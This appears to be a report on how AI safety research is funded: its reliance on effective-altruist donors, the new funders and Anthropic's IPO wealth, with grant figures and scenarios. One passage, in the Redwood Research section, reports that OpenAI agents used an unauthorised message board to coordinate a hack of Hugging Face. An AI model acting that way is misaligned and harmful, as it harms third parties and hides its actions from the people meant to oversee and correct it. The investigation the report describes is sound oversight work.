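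James Fox leads Schmidt's AI Safety Science programme and works more closely with its grants day to day than any outside adviser. He was previously research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre that houses academic, industry and nonprofit researchers, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*. One of his doctoral supervisors at Oxford was Alessandro Abate, who now has a grant from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Fox's career shows that he knows the field, but it isn't evidence of his views on effective altruism.

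### Staff who changed funders

The best-known move from an effective-altruist funder to a new one has little to do with AI safety. Jacob Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient before becoming the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, an appointment Taylor announced in March 2026. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), he described his work at Coefficient in the language of effective altruism and looked for neglected problems where a dollar could save or improve the most lives. He supported omega-3 for malnourished children, screening for sickle-cell disease and work on a strep A vaccine. That experience may well influence which diseases the foundation chooses, but its AI safety grants come from its resilience programme, which Wojciech Zaremba runs.

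Taylor named five senior appointees in the same announcement, and only Trefethen came from Coefficient. Three of the others, including Zaremba, had worked at OpenAI. The finance chief, Robert Kaiden, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter. Judging by where its staff came from, the foundation has much stronger ties to the company it controls than to effective altruism.

Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, moving from one new funder to another. Before Schmidt, he worked for the Bridgespan Group, which advises foundations and nonprofits. He also co-founded Instiglio, where he led the team that designed India's first impact bond, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*. In an impact bond, investors pay for a social programme and earn a return only if it works. None of these four organisations is an effective-altruist funder. Belinsky's job at the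 OpenAI Foundation is unclear, and he is not among the three people Manifund could identify on the foundation's resilience team.

Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, founded the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient has funded. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the center $1.25 million over two years in November 2022, following another grant that March, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and he advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) introduced him by his government role. The OpenAI Foundation had plenty of reasons to appoint him that were unrelated to effective altruism, and his committee there supervises the safety and security of OpenAI's systems,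 not grants.

People also move from new institutions to older ones. Tom Reed tested unreleased models at the UK AI Security Institute, then worked at the policy think tank GovAI, and is now a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. A single move in either direction is weak evidence that the British government depends on the movement.

### FAR.AI's $30 million

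FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems robust and hard to misuse, has both old and new funders. The main supporters behind its $30 million in commitments in 2025 were Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). FAR.AI published only the combined figure, but the usual size of some of these funders' grants allows a rough estimate of how it was divided.

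Each grantee in the AI Safety Fund's second cohort received about $450,000. Schmidt's first safety projects averaged $370,000. SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025, or about $390,000 each. One average grant from each of the three funders would come to $1.2 million, or 4% of FAR.AI's total. If each gave five times its average, they would supply $6 million, or a fifth of that total.

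The rest must have come from Coefficient, CSET or smaller supporters that FAR.AI did not name. Coefficient is the most likely source of most of it, since it often makes grants of that size. This inference is based on typical grants, and one unusually large award from CSET or SFF would weaken it. But it suggests that FAR.AI depends more on a single funder than its list of five implies.

FAR.AI's plans also require money for general expansion and policy work, which the new funders seldom give. It intended to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year, and increase its Alignment Workshops from two to three a year. It also planned to open a division to turn technical findings into policy proposals, and to develop ways to check AI companies' safety claims. Schmidt Sciences has excluded policy research from at least one of its safety calls, and it limits overheads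 to 10% of a grant, so a $370,000 grant can include at most $37,000 for rent, accounts and management. The AI Safety Fund is paying FAR.AI for one defined project.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents the range of donors as a way to protect the organisation's independence and help it survive changes in funding. That is partly true, since FAR.AI could probably lose its grant from Schmidt Sciences or the AI Safety Fund and still finish most of what it had planned. Losing Coefficient's funding would be far worse. If the rough estimate is right, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund would together have to give about 25 times what they gave to cover the $30 million.

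SFF, an effective-altruist funder, also sometimes relies on the judgement of groups it funds, including FAR.AI. In 2026 it invited nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and risks were in dispute, and FAR.AI is one of the four it has named. The panel cannot approve or veto a grant.

### From the AI Security Institute to Resolution

The biggest recent staff move was from government to a nonprofit with effective-altruist funding. Geoffrey Irving joined the AI Security Institute from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. He worked with the team that ran the Alignment Project. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called the job his favourite to date and said he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a research organisation.

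That organisation is Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, were also founders, and other researchers from the team joined them. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, an alignment research group, and include Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics. Resolution wants to find principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well elsewhere. It hopes to use AI systems for much of the work, and to use theory to help its researchers reject false results.

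Resolution's founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. In July, Coefficient promised $160 million, which its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

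| | Alignment Project, first round | Coefficient's grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £27 million (about $36 million) | $108 million, plus up to $52 million on conditions |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation |
| Route | Open call with more than 800 applications | Direct talks |
| Time taken | About seven months from launch to announcement | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
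| Funders | The institute and 15 partners | One |

The unconditional part alone is worth three times as much as the Alignment Project. The full $160 million would pay for roughly 265 grants at the project's average grant of about $600,000.

Irving had found it hard to raise money through the government scheme. After his team read the applications, he appealed publicly for another £13 million to £17 million because about 100 of them were very promising. New partners eventually helped the institute find £12 million, or about $16 million. Coefficient alone promised his next employer ten times that amount.

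Comparing totals is somewhat unfair to the government. The Alignment Project supported many separate groups, so one bad idea or poor manager could not harm much of the portfolio. Its university grantees also had buildings and, in many cases, permanent salaries. Resolution has to hire 40 to 80 people within two years and pay for a lot of computing. It plans to give its research directors substantial freedom to choose their subjects and staff, which should preserve some variety, but they will all answer to Irving.

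The institute lost its chief scientist, and several of the people who had run the first round of the Alignment Project left for Resolution in the months before the institute cancelled the second. These departures make a staff shortage a more plausible explanation for the cancellation, though the institute has not confirmed it.

Resolution's unconditional money includes a small budget for good alignment research at other organisations. One of the project's teams whose British grant had run out might therefore apply to people at Resolution it already knew from the institute, and continue its work with Coefficient's money. Resolution has not announced any such grants, and the budget is too small to replace a second round.

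Coefficient's money lets Resolution work independently of the AI companies. Its founders considered joining one, which would have given them easier access to frontier models, but they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles to alignment. They also thought the companies were pursuing too few approaches. But Resolution now depends entirely on one donor. It plans to seek a mix of funders once it has shown results, and it mentions the OpenAI Foundation as a possible source of new money for the field. If the foundation contributed to Resolution, a new funder would be supporting an organisation started with effective-altruist money.

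### Few experts or real dependence?

Institutions outside effective altruism also commonly share people with one another, so such overlap does not by itself indicate the movement's influence. Zico Kolter has a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and advised the Alignment Project. Yoshua Bengio advised the same project, has received money from Schmidt Sciences and was supposed to help ARIA's cancelled research organisation. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the British grants. LawZero's website has listed Irving among its people, giving his title at the institute but no role at LawZero (LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*). There is no evidence that this connection affected the award.

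A shortage of experts explains such overlaps well. Coefficient has far more AI grantmakers than Schmidt Sciences or the OpenAI Foundation. A new foundation that wants an experienced AI grantmaker has few other places to look, so it would probably end up with former Coefficient staff or advisers even if its donors disliked effective altruism.

The shortage of experienced researchers affects the older funders as well. The members of Irving's team had worked in AI companies, universities and the British government before they received the largest technical safety grant in Coefficient's history. Resolution's founders acknowledge the shortage and say they may be competing for people who could otherwise start new groups. They do not plan to train beginners, so someone else will have to fund that training.

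Money also flows in both directions. Tallinn contributed to the companies' AI Safety Fund, and Coefficient paid a quarter of the cost of the US National Science Foundation's safety programme. In both cases a new institution was spending some of the old donors' money, which is a closer tie than a shared adviser. But the National Science Foundation could have run a smaller programme without Coefficient, while Resolution has no other funder yet. The importance of these ties depends on how much of a budget would disappear if the donor withdrew, and how quickly someone else could replace it.

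The Alignment Project's economists and physicists are the best evidence that new money can reach people outside the older network. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT hold named chairs, and part of their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are at Stanford. The AI Security Institute's account of the two teams' work mentions no effective-altruist employer or donor. That does not prove that they never had one, but both teams have established careers and university posts that do not depend on Coefficient's funding decisions.

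Public records could show how typical they are. Schmidt Sciences has funded 48 safety projects in its first two cohorts, and the Alignment Project has funded another 60. Someone could look up the lead researchers in the grant databases of Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and count how many had received money from those funders before their new award and how many went back to them afterwards. If many had received earlier grants, that would suggest the new funders mostly support people the old ones had already found. It would be more worrying if many went back afterwards, because it would mean the new grants had not led to a lasting source of income.

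## What would continue if effective-altruist funding stopped

Suppose Coefficient Giving, SFF, Longview and the other effective-altruist funders stopped all payments at the end of 2026, including later instalments of grants they had already announced. Safety research inside AI companies and governments would continue much as before, and some university projects would find other sponsors. Many independent laboratories and most of the programmes that bring new people into the field would shrink or close.

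A sudden stop is unlikely, but the largest of these fortunes will not last forever. In remarks published by Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that she and Dustin Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their money. Other donors will have to take over at some point if the work is to continue.

### Companies, governments and universities

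AI companies pay their own safety researchers, so those researchers would keep their salaries. The companies would notice the change later, when they tried to recruit. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. According to Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. The companies could easily afford to train people themselves, but they would probably do so for their own purposes.

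Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so its core budget would continue until 2030, but the institute would lose a source of new methods. Coefficient funded Redwood Research's early work on AI control, a subject the institute now also works on. It also funded Cybench, a set of hacking tests from Stanford that evaluators run on frontier models before release. These methods would remain available, but researchers would develop replacements more slowly.

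On the other hand, the institute might find it easier to keep its staff. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes have struggled to do so. Coefficient is part of the reason in Britain, because its $160 million grant to Resolution now pays several of the institute's former researchers.

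University research would suffer more. Professors would keep their salaries, but their postdocs and students often depend on grants. Some of the money at risk reaches universities indirectly. For example, FAR.AI runs a grant programme for academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Coefficient, according to its *Grantmaking* page. One of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any human.

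Schmidt Sciences is the most obvious replacement, at perhaps $20 million a year. Ten one-year awards from the American government's AI Forge would add about $15 million. Together they would provide less than a quarter of the $157 million that Coefficient gave for technical safety work in 2025, although much of Coefficient's money went to nonprofits. Schmidt's recent delays suggest a laboratory could wait most of a year for a decision. Groups outside the United States would find it hardest to replace their funding, because AI Forge accepts only American universities and the Alignment Project has no second round.

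### Epoch AI and Redwood Research

Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI, such as how much computing power new models use. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more. Coefficient has given $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the disclosed total. Other donors with disclosed amounts have given $2.2 million, but more than half of that came from Jaan Tallinn and SFF and would also stop. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot project on unsolved mathematical problems, but the list does not include the amount.

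In September 2026, Coefficient announced $68 million for Epoch over three years. Its latest general grant, $22.7 million in October, is almost exactly a third of that and is probably the first year's instalment. If so, and no more followed, Epoch could work at its planned size until late 2027 and would then need to replace nearly all its donations. Since the start of 2025, Epoch has raised only about $1 million a year in listed gifts from other donors.

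Epoch also earns money from customers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its public research. It does not publish its income from this work, but donations still provide most of its funding. Without Coefficient, Epoch could probably survive as a smaller research consultancy. Its public datasets would be harder to maintain, because companies have little reason to pay for data their competitors can read for free. Coefficient gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for one such project, which tracks data centres. A smaller Epoch would also depend more on the AI companies whose claims it checks.

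Redwood Research would have less funding from other sources. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

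Berger told Semafor that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Redwood's accounts support it. Its 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, shows income of $22,100, spending of $2.92 million and assets of $6.56 million. Redwood could go a year with almost no income because it was small and had savings. Coefficient then gave it $36 million in November 2025, before the two-year grant of more than $70 million.

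If Coefficient stopped funding Redwood, Redwood would probably shrink to something like its 2024 size. At $35 million a year, it would spend its entire 2024 assets in about ten weeks, though it may hold much more now. The larger it grows on Coefficient's money, the harder it will be for another funder to replace that money. Schmidt Sciences could pay for a large research project at Redwood, but probably not for the whole organisation. The OpenAI Foundation could afford all of it, but then OpenAI's controlling shareholder would be funding a group that investigates OpenAI's mistakes.

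### Evaluators with other sources of income

METR has avoided relying on one donor. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money through SFF and Longview. METR does not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it would lose if effective-altruist funding stopped. However, it has more funders that might replace the lost money than any comparable group.

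Few others could copy METR quickly. It is well known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and large foundations prefer applicants with a reputation. It also needs a lot of money for its size. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it had to compete with AI companies for staff while pay at those companies was rising steeply.

Apollo Research has turned from grants to investors and customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, because a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research (2026), *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*). A separate team is building tools to monitor AI agents, starting with those that write software. This approach can fund work that customers want to buy, but Apollo still expects philanthropy to support its governance work and some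 of its research. One of its early investors, Macroscopic, belongs with the effective-altruist funders, so the movement's money helped to fund the change.

### Training for newcomers

Small grants for beginners come increasingly from BlueDot Impact. In September 2026 Coefficient handed it the programme that had paid people to change careers. By 1 November, BlueDot had awarded $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, an average of about $7,200, according to Manifund. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total. BlueDot could keep going for several years without Coefficient if it already holds most of that money, but if most of it is promised in future instalments, BlueDot might have to close its grant programmes within months, and MATS would be in similar trouble.

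The GTR AI Safety Fund is the best available replacement outside effective altruism. It supports individuals at any career stage and aims to give an initial response within 21 days. But its €50 million has to last three to seven years, which allows €7 million to €17 million a year for everything it does. Taking over BlueDot's grants would use a large part of that. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders it, and OpenAI's fellowship is better suited to people who can already do research.

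A loss of training money would do little visible damage at first, because laboratories would still have their current staff. A shortage of trained people would appear two or three years later, when laboratories needed to replace those staff.

### Policy and advocacy

Advocates for stricter AI rules would have the most difficulty. Schmidt Sciences and the British grant schemes do not pay for lobbying, and AI companies do not usually fund campaigns to restrict their own products. The Future of Life Institute could continue on its endowment, but it makes few grants. Small research groups without political donors would probably close within a year or two of their last grant.

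One large exception is Anthropic, which gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than five times what the Future of Life Institute granted in 2025. The donation shows that non-EA money for advocacy can arrive quickly. But a company is most likely to support rules it can accept, so groups that want to stop companies from building more powerful systems could not count on its money.

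The donor's identity also matters more in policy work than in laboratory research. Coefficient points out that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from European ones. Good Ventures may not suit some conservative groups that could do useful work. So the field already needs other donors for part of its policy work, and replacing effective-altruist funding would take several donors with different politics, not one rich foundation.

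### Can the field support itself?

One argument that safety research can now continue without effective-altruist funding is that companies and governments employ safety researchers, and effective altruists do not control those payrolls. Another is the supply of capable people. The Alignment Project had more promising applications than it could fund. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme, offered $1 million and received 581 applications, of which its reviewers endorsed 91. A new donor would therefore have plenty of projects to choose from, whereas Coefficient had to help create the field.

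The payrolls show that some safety work would continue. But a company's own researchers cannot replace outsiders who investigate it, and civil servants cannot easily campaign for laws that their ministers oppose. The applications are weaker evidence that the field could support itself. Grantmaking.ai funded only 33 projects, which suggests that the field has more good applicants than willing donors.

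The main argument that the field could not sustain itself without effective-altruist funding is that other funders provide only a small share of the grants. In addition, several of the new programmes made one or two rounds of awards and then stopped or announced nothing more, and almost none pays for training, advocacy or a nonprofit's general costs.

Coefficient's giving has grown so quickly that losing the older donors might only return the field to its 2024 size. That would be painful for the people who lost their jobs, but it would not end the work. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $250 million in 2026, all the new funders together will provide about $358 million, more than the roughly $270 million the whole field received in 2024, including effective-altruist money. However, the foundation's $250 million is an unconfirmed estimate.

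The short programmes are harder to discount. New funders might behave differently if Coefficient were gone, since they could no longer assume that it would fund a good project after their own grant ended. Relying on that would be risky, because foundations and companies have many other uses for their money.

Effective-altruist money has not filled all the gaps in what the new funders support. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff write that most useful activities probably have no significant project behind them. Their examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI systems from attack. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient is trying to find founders for "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" (*Project Tailwind*, 2026). The new funders could be more useful by taking on some of these problems than by copying Coefficient's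 existing grants.

### Coefficient's own case for more funders

Coefficient agrees that the field relies on it too heavily. In its 2025 article, it gave four reasons for wanting more donors: some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope, policy groups need varied backers, other funders can correct its mistakes, and the field needs more money. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risks as to AI safety.

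To support the third reason, Coefficient said it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. AISTOF was already funding some of that work independently, and Coefficient later had to catch up. With a single dominant funder, those researchers might have gone without money for longer.

Some grantees also refuse to take more than a minority of their income from one source. If a laboratory limits Good Ventures to just under half of its budget, $1 million from another donor lets it accept roughly $1 million more from Good Ventures. If that donor leaves, the laboratory has to turn down Good Ventures' money too or break its rule. The new funders can therefore matter more to such a group than their share of its income suggests. A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that some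 good organisations still have gaps in their budgets because they are looking for other donors, whose money is scarcer.

Coefficient has an interest in how this problem is solved. It told new donors that it could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, and in 2025 it was already advising over 20 of them. If most new donors follow its advice, the field will have more donors, but the same people will choose the projects. That would protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, but it would do less to correct Coefficient's errors.

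*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world award AI safety grants. Coefficient employs a large share of them, so other funders would find them hard to avoid. If Coefficient closed, the OpenAI Foundation or a new donor could hire some of its staff within months, which would probably be the quickest way to rebuild.

### The money from Anthropic

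Donors who made their money from AI could soon give far more than any of the amounts above. Berger told Semafor that if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, the companies' new philanthropists might give away around $40 billion a year. He compared that to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than 10% of American giving. The projection is based on Nan Ransohoff's estimate, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient.

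Anthropic listed first, selling shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table shows the value of its promised gifts at that price, based on the number of shares in Anthropic's own fund and TechCrunch's estimates for the staff scheme.

| Source of money | Value ($ billion) | Earliest likely date | Status |
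|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | No timetable | Company has contributed the shares |
| Employees' pledged shares | 20 | Mostly spring 2027 | Employees have pledged them |
| Company's match for employees | 46 | Mostly spring 2027 | Depends on the pledges |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 112 | Partly May 2027, the rest by November | Not legally binding |

The total is about $248 billion. If the owners gave away a tenth of it in one year, AI safety would need to receive 4% of the gifts to match Coefficient's $1 billion. That seems plausible for people who work at an AI company concerned with safety. But Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not chosen recipients. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity, have no annual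 deadline for giving the money away.

The company's early giving has not gone mainly to alignment research either. It has promised $50 million to San Francisco Bay Area charities, $200 million for the effects of AI on jobs and $150 million for a program that places young workers at nonprofits. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warned in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the editors of Asterisk asked whether there are enough capable people to put the money to use.

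The organisations with the strictest rules cannot take money from employees of frontier AI companies. METR refuses such donations, including gifts that employees direct through someone else. It used to accept employees' donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Growing AI fortunes could still help METR indirectly. If Anthropic's employees paid for university research and training, donors with no stake in the industry could concentrate on evaluators such as METR.

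### What a fall in AI shares would do

TNW described the new dependence this way: "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Like a financial derivative, whose value depends on the price of something else, the budget for checking AI companies would rise and fall with the price of their shares.

Replacing Coefficient with the current new funders would mostly exchange dependence on one group of donors for dependence on the AI industry. Of the $358 million that the new funders might provide in 2026, about $305 million, or 85%, would come from the OpenAI Foundation, Nvidia and Mercor. The other $53 million or so would come from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the GTR fund, whose donor is himself a technology investor.

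Anthropic's share price has already moved a lot. In October 2026, Sataua used the latest private share price to value the founders' pledge at almost $80 billion (*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). When Anthropic went public less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, a fall of 21%.

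A crash could hurt many donors at once. The OpenAI Foundation would have less to give, Anthropic's employees might keep more for themselves, and companies might cut their safety teams and buy fewer evaluations from groups such as Apollo. Some grantees would also lose savings. Epoch, for example, invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, the year FTX collapsed.

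Epoch expects its investments to gain most in the situations where its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, Epoch will have more to study and more money to study it with. The world may need less safety research if AI disappoints. But share prices can fall even if AI doesn't slow down. Investors might decide that competition will destroy profits, or a serious accident might frighten them. Independent investigators would then lose funding while the need for their work stayed the same or grew.

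Even a severe fall in the new fortunes would leave a lot of money. If the gifts in the table lost 80% of their value, about $50 billion would remain. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and gave 4% of the spending to AI safety, the field would receive about $200 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to it in 2024. The greater danger is that laboratories will hire staff based on peak share prices and have to dismiss them a year later. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and paying for several years of work in advance. Anthropic's founders cannot do much of this yet, because they have to hold some of their shares for up to a year after the flotation.

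### Is it effective-altruist money?

Anthropic has unusually close links to effective altruism. As doctoral students, two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charities could do the most good. Moskovitz invested early, but he and Tuna have since moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president (METR's *Holden Karnofsky*). Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives", while Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

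Not every gift from an Anthropic employee is effective-altruist. Roughly half of the company's approximately 5,300 employees take part in its donation scheme, and some will support food banks, universities or churches. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children, which few effective altruists would prioritise.

Classifying the gifts makes more sense than classifying the givers. Money counts as effective-altruist if an employee lets Coefficient choose the recipients, because the movement's grantmakers then decide where it goes, using the movement's criteria. A gift the same employee makes directly to a university laboratory for their own reasons does not count. The company's match should be classified the same way as the gift it accompanies. The Public Benefit Fund is best counted as company money until Anthropic explains who will run it.

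The source of the money, though, matters more than its label in determining what would continue if effective-altruist funding stopped. Anthropic employees could keep giving if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped, so their donations would make funding for Coefficient's grantees more secure even if every dollar passed through Coefficient. The grantees would still depend on the movement's judgement, and their funding would depend more on Anthropic's share price.
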